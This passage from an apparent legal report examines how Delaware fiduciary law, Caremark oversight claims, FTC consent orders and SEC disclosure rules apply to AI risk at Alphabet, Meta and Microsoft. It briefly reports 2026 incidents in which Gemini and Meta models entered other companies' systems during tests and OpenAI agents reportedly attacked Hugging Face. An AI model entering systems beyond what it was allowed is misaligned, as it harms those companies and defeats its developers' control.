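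This procedure would matter if Meta bought an AI company from Zuckerberg, but not if he decided when to release a model. Two lesser-known parts of SB 21 are more relevant to safety. Controllers no longer have to pay damages for mere carelessness in that role. The statute also limits shareholders' demands to see company records, which Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) presents as protection against "vexatious" requests. Shareholders can usually still get minutes and papers that went to the board, but not ordinary emails. If engineers discussed a danger only among themselves, a shareholder would struggle to find out before suing.

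### Microsoft and Washington law

Microsoft's directors are bound by Washington law, which probably leads to the same result. The state's corporation statute requires directors to act in good faith, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and in a way they reasonably believe to be in the company's best interests. Washington courts apply their own business judgment rule. Washington companies can also limit directors' liability for damages, much as Delaware companies can.

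McRitchie v. Zuckerberg does not bind a Washington court, so a Microsoft shareholder could try the same argument there. But the judge would very likely consult Laster's opinion, because Washington courts often look to Delaware on company law. SB 21 does not apply to Microsoft either, but Microsoft has no controlling shareholder who could have benefited from it.

### A six-month delay

Imagine that a safety team tells a board that delaying a new model by six months would lower the chance of a catastrophe. The finance chief says the delay would cost the company $5 billion. Let q be the reduction in the probability of the catastrophe, H the total harm it would do, and s the fraction of that harm that would fall on the company through lawsuits, lost business and new restrictions. The delay pays for itself, from the company's point of view, if

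q × s × H > $5 billion

For society as a whole, s drops out, and the delay is worthwhile if q × H is more than about $5 billion. (The true figure may be lower, since some of the company's lost profit would go to competitors.)

Suppose a delay would cost the company $5 billion and cut the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would do $2 trillion of harm and the company would bear a tenth of it, the delay is worth $20 billion to society but only $2 billion to the company. Even if the catastrophe were larger, the delay might not be worth much more to shareholders, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

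The directors do not have to accept these estimates. If they thought the delay would cut the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points, or that the company would bear more than a quarter of the harm, the delay would pay for itself on their estimates. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ by much more than that. A court applying the business judgment rule would not redo the calculation, so the directors' protection depends mainly on whether they informed themselves and what they honestly believed.

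| Directors' reason for the delay | Likely result if a shareholder sues |
|---|---|
| An accident could bring huge damages or a ban on our products | Protected |
| Customers and researchers will leave if we look reckless | Protected |
| The law requires safeguards that are not ready | Protected, and a knowing release would be disloyal |
| Our shareholders own the whole economy, which an accident would damage | Not protected by this reason alone |
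| Shareholders will never get the money back, but the delay may save lives | Not protected |

Even in the last case, a shareholder would first have to learn the directors' reason. To bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf, she would then have to ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because too many directors are compromised. A pension fund that sued Facebook's directors over the cost of an earlier lawsuit lost because it had done neither, according to Justia's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*.

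Under the three-part test from that case, as the law firm Reed Smith (2021) describes it, the shareholder can skip the request if at least half the directors benefited personally from the decision, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or depend on someone who benefited or faces such liability. Directors who had openly sacrificed the company's interests might well fail this test, because exculpation does not cover bad faith. However, their lawyers would probably have made sure that the minutes recorded a more defensible reason for the decision.

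If the board rejected the delay, members of the public could not sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty, because the directors owe that duty only to the company and its shareholders. Anyone the model later injured could sue the company under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

A shareholder would have little more success. On the figures above, the directors saved the company $5 billion by accepting a risk that cost it $2 billion, and a court would be unlikely to call that irrational. If their only fault was skimming the safety team's report, exculpation would protect them from damages. It would also make the suit harder to bring, because directors who are not liable for damages for carelessness do not face a substantial likelihood of liability for it. An argument about the shareholder's other investments would fail for the same reason McRitchie's did.

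She would have a much better case if the directors knew that the release was illegal, or if most of them had a personal interest in it beyond owning the company's stock. She might also argue that they had no working system for hearing about such dangers, a separate claim that is difficult to win. In each case she would usually have to wait for something to go wrong, because until then the company would have made $5 billion and lost nothing.

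## When are directors liable for failing to oversee AI risk?

Directors are liable for poor oversight only if they act in bad faith. They must have made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting a central risk to the board, or have known about a serious problem and deliberately ignored it. Directors who tried but did the job badly are usually not liable. Shareholders have had the most success with these claims where a company broke the law or endangered lives in a heavily regulated business. Legislatures have only recently begun to pass AI safety laws whose violation could support such a claim.

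### From Caremark to Boeing

The oversight duty takes its name from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after its staff illegally paid doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that brought the company no money, because he thought the shareholders would probably have lost. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He called a claim that directors had failed to do this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win.

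The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach ten years later in Stone v. Ritter. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases they must know they are not doing their job. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance program, and its failure did not prove that they had acted in bad faith. The court also classed oversight failures as disloyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect directors from damages for them.

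Shareholders with oversight claims rarely got past a motion to dismiss until Marchand v. Barnhill in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received several bad test results, but the results did not appear in the board's minutes, and the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors themselves had to try to monitor it.

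The Boeing case followed in 2021. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let shareholders pursue claims that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash. The defendants' insurers later paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle.

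Officers have an oversight duty too. In 2023 Laster refused to dismiss a claim that the head of human resources at McDonald's had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. He held that officers must watch for problems in their own area and report serious ones upward. He then dismissed the claim against the directors, who had responded to the same problem with new policies and training.

At Alphabet, the officer most exposed to such a claim is probably Kent Walker, the chief legal officer. Alphabet says he oversees the teams that handle responsible AI development, legal risk and compliance. It is less clear whether Hassabis or Wang would count as an officer of his parent company, because each runs only part of the company.

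### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Citigroup lost billions on American mortgages in the financial crisis, and shareholders said its directors had ignored obvious warnings. Chandler, the judge who later decided the craigslist case, dismissed the oversight claim in 2009 because the warnings were signs of a falling housing market, not of lawbreaking at Citigroup. He reasoned that banks make money by taking risks, and that the business judgment rule forbids courts from punishing directors for misjudging those risks.

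The SolarWinds case is closer to AI. Russian hackers put malicious code into the company's software, which then reached as many as 18,000 customers. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had made two committees responsible for cybersecurity, but neither reported to the full board on it in the two years before the attack. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business but dismissed the case in 2022. The company had not broken any law that required particular safeguards, and criminals had caused the damage. The committees' work was poor, but he did not think it showed bad faith.

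Glasscock did not rule out liability for an extreme business risk. A shareholder could argue that a model capable of killing people resembles a faulty airplane much more than a bad mortgage. But Boeing and Blue Bell operated under detailed safety regulation, which gave their directors specific things to monitor. Until recently, an American company that released a dangerous model without testing it might not have broken any law.

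AI statutes make oversight claims against directors easier. California, for example, now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Directors who learn that the company is ignoring its framework and let this continue are knowingly tolerating a violation of the law, which breaches their duty of loyalty. But where a statute lets the company write its own framework, a vague one is hard to violate, and directors who approve a weak but lawful framework are in the same position as Citigroup's directors.

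### The Facebook case

Facebook's directors came closer than any others to a court judgment on their oversight. The lawsuit against them began in 2018, after reports that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had misused the personal data of tens of millions of users. Facebook had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 to get users' permission before sharing their data. The FTC found that Facebook had broken this agreement and fined the company $5 billion in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2025).

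The shareholders said the directors let the violations continue and then accepted an inflated fine so that the FTC would not pursue Zuckerberg personally. The second accusation concerns loyalty to Zuckerberg, which made the case stronger than a pure oversight claim. The case also had far more evidence than most. Three institutional investors, including the California teachers' pension fund, obtained 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*.

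The trial opened on July 16, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes it as the first trial of a Caremark claim. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* reports that one witness defended the directors' wish to protect Zuckerberg, saying they considered him essential to the business and had seen no sign that he was personally involved in the Cambridge Analytica affair. The two sides settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg had to testify.

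The defendants agreed to pay Meta $190 million, and the board agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers, as Hals reported for Reuters. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved the deal in April 2026. The shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion, and insurers are paying under the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). (Delaware does not let a company reimburse its directors for a judgment in a derivative suit, but it can buy them insurance.)

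The settlement equals less than 4 percent of the FTC's fine. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30 percent of it, which could leave Meta with as little as $133 million, or eight to nine hours of its planned capital spending for 2026. A sum this small would not deter Meta from taking risks with AI. The prospect of testifying in public may be a stronger deterrent, since the defendants settled just before several of the best-known among them were due to take the stand.

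Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the directors had breached their duty. Delaware's oversight cases might also stop applying to Meta, whose officials have publicly said they are considering incorporating outside the state, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

### Alphabet's settlement and its new committee

Pension funds for Detroit's police and firefighters and for employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sued Alphabet's directors and officers in December 2021. They claimed that the defendants had allowed Google to break competition law in search, advertising and its app store. The defendants denied any wrongdoing. They also argued that the funds could not sue because they had not shown that asking the board to act would be futile, according to Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025). (Scott+Scott is the law firm that represented the funds.)

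Under the settlement, Alphabet agreed to spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years, and nobody paid it damages. It also agreed to keep most of the reforms for at least four years. The reforms include a council of senior executives that meets at least quarterly, supported by a steering committee of vice presidents. The settlement also required the board to create a Risk and Compliance Committee, which took over legal and regulatory matters from the audit committee.

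Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco was skeptical of Alphabet's settlement commitment to spend $500 million over ten years. At a July 2025 hearing, she compared it to promising her son an allowance of at least $15 when he already got $20 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, said that a single project to centralize compliance had cost $78 million in 2024, well above the settlement's average of $50 million a year. Lin concluded that Alphabet would probably spend much more than $500 million over the decade anyway, and Feldman agreed. He also said that most of the money might go to complying with European AI regulation.

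Judge Lin approved the settlement mainly because of the risk and compliance committee. Feldman told her the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that Alphabet would not otherwise have agreed to it. He wanted her approval and so had a reason to exaggerate, but the dates support him. *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Lin gave final approval on September 30, 2025, and cut the lawyers' requested fee from $80 million to $37 million. She entered judgment on October 22, and the board adopted the committee's charter the same day (Alphabet, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, 2025).

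The settlement therefore produced the committee. Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, wrote in his letter to shareholders before the 2026 annual meeting that the committee reflected the board's "commitment to robust oversight", but he did not mention the lawsuit.

The committee met once in 2025, which is reasonable for its first ten weeks. Its charter calls for at least four meetings a year. Its membership is a more serious weakness. The funds' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, had argued that the audit committee was too absorbed in financial figures to deal with compliance, yet the new committee has the same three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. They were already busy with the audit committee, which met thirteen times in 2025. The new committee gives them separate meetings, minutes and reports on compliance, but it adds no one with more time or a different view.

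Coughlin's complaint described both kinds of oversight failure. Some warnings, such as European fines, appeared in board minutes with no sign that the directors had responded. Others never reached the board. Better reporting helps with the second problem but doesn't make directors act on what they hear. Lin raised this in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), asking how notifying the board of warnings would address the complaint's central concern. At the hearing, she described that concern as a board captured by insiders.

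The court can still enforce Alphabet's settlement with its investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). Alphabet's board therefore could not abolish the committee until at least autumn 2029, although it could abolish one it had created voluntarily at any time.

### Which directors watch AI?

No Alphabet board committee has a charter that specifically assigns it responsibility for AI, according to SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026). SHARE, a Canadian investor group, was campaigning for a change and had filed the AI oversight proposal for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. Alphabet's board did not dispute the point, but replied that broad wording keeps the committees "nimble and flexible".

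Alphabet cites its *Corporate Governance Guidelines* for the full board's role. The board intends these guidelines as a flexible framework, not as "a set of binding legal obligations". Shareholders could not sue merely because the directors had departed from them.

SHARE reports that the charter of Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee covers responsible AI, and that of Meta's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee covers generative AI. At Amazon, where shareholders voted down an AI committee, oversight of AI appears to fall to the full board and its existing committees. SHARE also cites a survey by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, which found that 63 percent of the hundred largest American listed companies had assigned AI oversight to a particular committee.

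A charter that names AI makes it harder to claim that the board had no oversight system. In the SolarWinds case, assigning cybersecurity to committees helped protect the directors even though the committees did little. But a committee that receives detailed safety reports gives a plaintiff more warnings to point to. Coughlin suspected that other technology companies had avoided compliance committees for this reason. A board that wanted to minimize its legal risk might prefer to have a committee but tell it little, although safety requires nearly the opposite.

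### The Gemini and Meta intrusions

Two reported incidents in 2026 show how the test might apply to AI. A Gemini model got into three companies' systems during an outside test in May, and a Meta model got into another company's systems. An oversight claim would depend mainly on what the directors knew beforehand, which normally only board records can show.

A shareholder could first ask for those records. Delaware law requires her to show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, and a report of an accident might not be enough. Even if she succeeded, SB 21 would largely limit her to board-level papers, so she would probably not see test logs or the safety team's emails. The Alphabet funds got much more, largely because Google had already given over a million pages to the Texas attorney general and agreed to share them during settlement talks. Without a government investigation of the intrusions,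 a similar collection may not exist.

Gaps in the board minutes could help a shareholder suing Alphabet's directors. If the minutes showed that the directors often discussed AI strategy but never whether models stayed within their limits during tests, she could compare them with Boeing's directors, who had discussed the 737 MAX mostly as a product. But Alphabet has a risk committee, an executives' council and an annual company-wide risk assessment, so a claim that it had no reporting system would very likely fail.

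To claim that the directors ignored a warning, she would need evidence that they received one before the intrusion. For example, the safety team might have told the board that an earlier model had escaped a test, and the directors might have decided to carry on without new safeguards. If they first heard of the problem in May, the claim fails for that incident. In a case about a later incident, the intrusion would itself count as a warning, as the first 737 MAX crash did.

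The shareholder would also want to show that someone broke the law. The federal computer crime statute forbids intentional access to a computer without permission, and Google could reply that nobody intended the model to enter those systems. That defense would be weaker if the company repeated the same test without fixing the problem. The shareholder would also benefit from a difference between this case and SolarWinds, since outside criminals attacked SolarWinds, while here the company's own model entered the systems without permission.

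She would then need to explain why she had not asked the board to sue. Alphabet has ten directors, so she would have to disqualify at least five, but the risk committee has only three members. The board's claim that all its directors oversee AI might help her, because she could argue that a warning about AI would have reached everyone.

A shareholder bringing a claim at Meta might have a different route. If Zuckerberg himself had ignored a warning, directors who depend on him could count as unable to judge the claim fairly. His voting control alone would not prove that they depend on him, and the shareholder would still need evidence that he had known about the warning.

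Finally, a derivative suit recovers the company's losses, so there is little to recover if the intrusions cost Google or Meta little. But the companies whose systems the models entered could sue for their own losses. If Google or Meta had to pay them a large sum, shareholders could seek to recover it from the directors for the company.

On the known facts, a suit over either intrusion would probably fail before trial. No shareholder appears to have brought one, and no court seems to have ruled yet on whether a board failed to oversee the safety of a frontier model. A suit would be much stronger if the board had been briefed and had done nothing before a second intrusion, and the company had also failed to make a report that an AI statute required.

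## What have regulators' orders required of technology company boards?

Regulators have required technology companies' boards to create committees, receive regular reports and certify that the company is complying. The most demanding order is the one Facebook accepted from the FTC in 2019, which still binds Meta. Breaking it could cost the company billions of dollars. But the order does not let the board's privacy committee veto a product, and it covers people's data, not dangerous AI capabilities.

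### How a consent order works

The FTC enforces federal competition law and a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. When its staff believe a company has broken the law, they draft a complaint and usually try to settle. In a settlement, the company accepts obligations, normally without admitting the allegations. The FTC's commissioners then vote on whether to issue those obligations as a consent order, which ordinarily does not need a judge's approval.

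FTC orders usually last twenty years. During that time the company must keep records and answer the FTC's requests for documents and testimony. Privacy orders typically also require the company to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy program every two years.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. If the company then violates an FTC order, the FTC can ask the Justice Department to sue for a penalty for each violation. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) put the maximum at $42,530 per violation, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $53,088 by 2025. If a court counted a million deceived users as a million violations, the maximum total penalty would exceed $50 billion.

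Courts award far less than that. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *In re Facebook, Inc*, cite a case against the satellite broadcaster Dish Network in which the theoretical maximum penalty was over $727 billion. The judge found years of reckless conduct and awarded $168 million, about 0.02 percent of the maximum.

The FTC can also reopen an order and impose tougher terms. It must first give the company a chance to respond, and the company can appeal to a federal court. Chopra listed refunds to consumers as another option, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the section of the FTC Act he cited does not allow them.

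An order also binds a company's officers and directors, even if it does not name them. According to Chopra, they must take all reasonable steps to make the company comply, and they can be personally liable if they don't. The FTC has used this power against executives of smaller firms.

### What Facebook agreed to

Facebook's first order, from 2012, settled a complaint that the company had misled users about who could see their data. Facebook agreed not to mislead users again, to get their consent before overriding their privacy settings, and to run a privacy program with outside assessments. The order gave the board no special role. The accounting firm PwC, which assessed the program during the years when Facebook broke the order, concluded in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working.

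The replacement is in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). Because this settlement included a penalty, it went to federal judge Timothy Kelly, who approved it in April 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the new terms into force four days later. They will last twenty years, until at least April 2040, and a new federal complaint alleging a breach would normally restart that period.

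Facebook had to create a privacy committee on its board, made up entirely of independent directors who understand compliance and can read a privacy policy. The committee meets at least four times a year. Managers must brief it on the privacy program and any serious risks, and it must meet the outside assessor without managers present. Facebook needs the committee's approval to appoint or remove the assessor and the employees responsible for the program. The committee cannot approve or reject products and does not control the program's budget.

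The full board can appoint someone to the privacy committee, or nominate someone for election to the board, only if a separate nominating committee recommends them. The nominating committee is also made up of independent directors.

Facebook also had to change its charter to make committee members harder to remove. Shareholders need two thirds of all the votes to remove a member for doing the committee's work in good faith, even if they give another reason as a pretext. Zuckerberg holds 61 percent, so he would need roughly a seventh of the remaining votes. Because the rule is in the charter, a removed director could challenge her removal in a Delaware court without waiting for the FTC.

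But the rule covers only removal, and Meta's directors stand for election every year. The nominating committee controls whom the board nominates, but shareholders can nominate candidates too, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect his own candidates. It seems he could replace a troublesome committee member within about a year without removing anyone.

Zuckerberg, as chief executive, and the employees in charge of Facebook's privacy program must certify to the FTC every quarter that the program complies in all material respects, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. Simons and colleagues warned that a false certificate would expose Zuckerberg to personal civil and criminal penalties. The criminal statute they cite punishes knowing and willful lies to the government, so an honest mistake would not be a crime.

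The order also allows him to rely solely on his own knowledge, certificates from subordinates, and summaries of privacy reviews and incident reports, without investigating further. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that he lied unless someone had told him about the problem or it appeared in those summaries.

According to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*, FTC chair Joe Simons compared the arrangement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes executives certify their company's financial statements. Chopra replied that those executives certify against accounting standards. Facebook's privacy program had no comparable standards, so Zuckerberg would mostly be certifying that the company had followed its procedures.

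Facebook chooses and pays the assessor of its privacy program, but the privacy committee and an FTC official must approve the choice. The assessor must test the program and explain the evidence for each finding. In 2018, the lawyer Megan Gray complained that assessments under earlier orders often just accepted what managers said. The new order forbids findings that rely primarily on managers' assertions and requires the assessor to give the FTC its supporting documents on request.

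Before Facebook launches or changes a product that uses personal information, it must review the privacy risks. If the risks are material, it must record what data it will collect, what could go wrong, and which safeguards it rejected and why. The chief executive and the assessor receive these reviews each quarter, and the FTC can ask for them. Facebook can still launch a risky product once it has documented the risks and put some safeguards in place.

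The last of the governance clauses leaves directors' fiduciary duties unchanged, so members of the privacy committee owe no such duty to users.

### The argument among the commissioners

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two, with both Democrats opposed, Common Dreams (2019) reported. Chopra argued that Facebook broke the law because doing so was profitable, and that the settlement did not change that incentive. Facebook earned more when it knew more about its users. It had let apps that spent enough on advertising keep collecting data, while cutting off apps that spent less. The new order limited a few specific practices, such as using phone numbers provided for security to target advertising, but otherwise let Facebook decide how much data to collect. Chopra compared this to asking carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of requiring them to install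 seatbelts.

Chopra also thought that Facebook had probably gained more than $5 billion from its violations. By contrast, Google's penalty for breaking its own privacy order in 2012 was over five times what it had gained. The settlement released Facebook's officers and directors from all claims that they had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, including violations the FTC did not know about. Chopra pointed out that his colleagues had cited no deposition of Zuckerberg or any other officer or director.

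The other Democrat, Rebecca Slaughter, doubted that the order would have a "meaningful disciplining effect". She wanted to take both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court, according to NewsBusters' *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019).

Simons and colleagues answered that a trial would have taken years and that they would probably have won less. The $5 billion penalty was about 23 percent of Facebook's 2018 profit, nearly double the largest proportion a court had awarded in an FTC case. They had no evidence that Facebook's board structure was illegal, so they thought a judge was unlikely to change it. They considered limits on data collection a matter for Congress. They also argued that committees, certificates and outside assessments would make it much harder for Zuckerberg to ignore privacy or claim he didn't know about a problem.

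The majority had the better argument about the money, given how little the court took from Dish. But it exaggerated when it claimed that the order would "extinguish" Zuckerberg's ability to make privacy decisions alone. Other people now have to review a product and record its risks, but none of them can overrule him. Chopra also exaggerated when he wrote that Zuckerberg's duty to shareholders "all but requires him to maximize data collection", because the business judgment rule gives executives much more freedom than that.

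### The 2023 attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC moved to change the order without Meta's consent. It said the assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy program, and it alleged new violations. Facebook had promised to stop giving an app someone's data once that person had not used the app for 90 days. The FTC alleged that apps had still received some data since this cutoff launched in April 2018, in violation of both the 2012 order and its replacement. On Messenger Kids, a service for children under 13, coding errors had let children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

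The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from data about users under 18. It also proposed to bar Meta from releasing new products until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program fully complied. The assessor could then have blocked a release, including that of an AI product. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted to start the process, doubted whether the FTC had the authority to impose the restriction on minors' data.

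Meta first asked Judge Kelly to stop the FTC. He ruled in November 2023 that he had no power to do so, because the terms were in the FTC's order, not the court's. Meta then sued, arguing that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional because commissioners act as both prosecutor and judge, the company gets no jury, and the law limits the president's power to dismiss commissioners. In March 2024 another federal judge, Randolph Moss, refused to halt the FTC's case, and an appeals court also declined to do so.

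The proceeding was still active in January 2025, when the FTC's docket (2025) listed a new order and a concurrence by Andrew Ferguson, who became chair later that month. Since then, the FTC does not appear to have made a final change to the 2019 terms, and Meta does not appear to have won a ruling on its constitutional claims. President Trump dismissed Commissioners Slaughter and Bedoya in March 2025. Meta's complaint that commissioners were too independent of the president is now much less of a concern.

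### How other companies' boards compare

Microsoft received two antitrust judgments in November 2002, after a court found that it had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. One settled the case with the Justice Department and some of the states, and appointed three outside technical experts to monitor the company. The other, for the states that refused to settle, required a compliance committee of at least three directors who had never worked for Microsoft, and a compliance officer who answered to both the committee and the chief executive.

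Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly imposed the second judgment after a contested hearing on remedies, so it is a counterexample to the Facebook majority's view that a court would be unlikely to order changes in governance. However, it was an antitrust case, and Microsoft had already lost on liability.

| Order | What prompted it | What it required of directors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002, with the Justice Department | Illegal protection of the Windows monopoly | No board committee; outside experts and an internal officer monitored compliance |
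| Microsoft, 2002, for the states that did not settle | The same conduct | A compliance committee of at least three directors who had never been employees |
| Google, 2011 | Sharing of Gmail users' contacts through Buzz, a social network | No specific role; the company must run a privacy program and obtain outside assessments |
| Facebook, 2019 | Breach of its 2012 privacy order | An independent privacy committee with quarterly meetings and some protection from removal |
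| Equifax, 2019 | Theft of data on about 147 million people | The board or a committee must certify compliance every year |
| Twitter, 2022 | Use of security phone numbers and email addresses for advertising | The board must receive the written privacy and security program every year |

Equifax, a credit bureau, is the only company in the table whose directors must certify compliance. At Facebook, Zuckerberg and the compliance staff certify it. A director who signs a certificate has a reason to question managers closely, and the certificate would be useful evidence if she had known it was false.

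### Did the orders change what companies did?

The early privacy orders did not stop repeat offenses. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, less than a year after its order took effect. Twitter broke a 2011 order and paid $150 million in 2022. According to Chopra, Facebook broke its 2012 order within months by changing its privacy settings in a way that hid how to opt out of sharing data with apps. Facebook's share price rose in July 2019 when the press reported the size of its $5 billion penalty, so the penalty does not seem to have frightened investors.

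The 2019 order changed how much Meta spends on privacy. The company said in early 2025 that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program since 2019. Spending and staffing don't prove that users are better protected, and European privacy law was also pushing Meta to do more on privacy. The order doesn't require a person to conduct the reviews it mandates, and NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and other product risks.

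Microsoft mostly complied with its antitrust judgments, but it documented some of its technology so late that the court extended parts of the judgments from 2007 to May 2011. That same month, perhaps by coincidence, Microsoft stopped offering about 15 million European Windows users a choice of browsers, breaking a separate promise to the European Commission. Microsoft blamed a technical error, which nobody inside the company caught for over a year. The Commission fined it €561 million.

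Twitter provides the best evidence that an order can restrain a controlling owner. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and became its only director, so reports to the board went to him alone. Its heads of privacy, security and compliance resigned two weeks later. Musk told staff to give outside writers full access to internal systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in 2024 that experienced security employees had put safeguards in place instead, because full access would have violated the order. The order gave employees a legal reason to resist Musk when the board could not check him.

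Orders of this kind probably work mainly by giving employees a government-enforced document to cite when they object to an executive's plan, and by producing reviews and reports that investigators can use as evidence. There is much less evidence that a board committee created by an order has ever stopped anything, although a committee that did so quietly would leave little public trace.

### Do existing orders cover AI?

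Meta's order covers some AI work. Its privacy review clauses apply to any new or modified product or practice that uses personal information, so Meta must review the risks before it trains a model on users' photos or launches a chatbot that stores their conversations. A completely new product, or one directed at minors, automatically requires the longer written assessment. Meta must also not misrepresent how it protects this data. The order requires users' consent before Meta shares their private posts and profile details with outsiders, but that rule doesn't cover training by Meta itself.

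The review clauses bind Meta and WhatsApp. They apply to Meta Superintelligence Labs because it is a division of Meta. If Meta moved the Labs into a subsidiary, the clauses would still cover data that Meta shared with the subsidiary, but perhaps not data the subsidiary collected itself.

The FTC's order mostly does not cover dangerous capabilities. It would not require Meta to tell the privacy committee that a model could help someone build a weapon. Its incident-reporting rule applies when an outsider obtains or misuses the data of at least 500 Meta users in violation of Meta's terms, so it would probably not cover the 2026 case in which a Meta model entered another company's systems. The committee's charter now also covers generative AI, but the order does not require that.

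Google's 2011 order runs until at least October 2031. It covers the privacy risks of both new and existing products, so it applies to Gemini's handling of personal data but not to other risks, such as Gemini's ability to attack computer networks. In a competition case, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google in September 2025 from making exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app, after finding that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in search.

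Amazon is under an order that directly limits AI training. In 2023 it paid $25 million to settle a case over children's voice recordings that its Alexa assistant had kept for too long. The settlement forbids Amazon to create or improve its models with voice recordings that customers have asked it to delete. The FTC is also investigating whether Microsoft illegally monopolizes business software and cloud computing, including with its Copilot assistant, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The FTC has not issued an order in that investigation.

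### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating AI developers over possible harm to consumers. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and others engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and will probably consider harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

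The FTC's probe of OpenAI and Anthropic has so far produced demands for information. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked both companies for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents and safeguards. The agency also plans to question their top executives and later send demands to other AI companies. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that as of October 1 the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

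Google and Meta have not been publicly named as recipients of these demands. Both received demands in an earlier inquiry in September 2025, when the FTC asked seven companies how they protected children and teenagers who use chatbots, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025).

If the FTC decides that OpenAI or Anthropic misled the public about safety, the likely first result is a consent order, with penalties only if the company later breaks it. Google and Meta are already under FTC privacy orders, so they could face penalties immediately if an AI product misled people about the privacy of their data. If they misled people about whether a model could escape its controls, those orders would probably not apply, and the FTC would have to start with a new consent order.

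## What must the parent companies tell investors about AI risk?

The parent companies must tell investors about AI risks that are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A danger to the public counts only to the extent that it would matter to them as investors. Even then, a company can sometimes say nothing without committing fraud. It runs a greater legal risk if it warns that something might happen when it already has. The SEC can enforce these rules, as can investors who lost money because of a misleading statement, but people injured by a model can't.

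### Which reports cover AI?

A listed American company files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. The annual report lists the main risks to the business, called risk factors. A 10-Q updates that list, describes legal proceedings and includes executives' certifications about the company's disclosure controls, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026).

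Both reports also include management's discussion and analysis, where managers explain the financial results. They must discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. In its report for 2024, for example, Amazon said it was shortening the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, partly because AI was making equipment obsolete faster.

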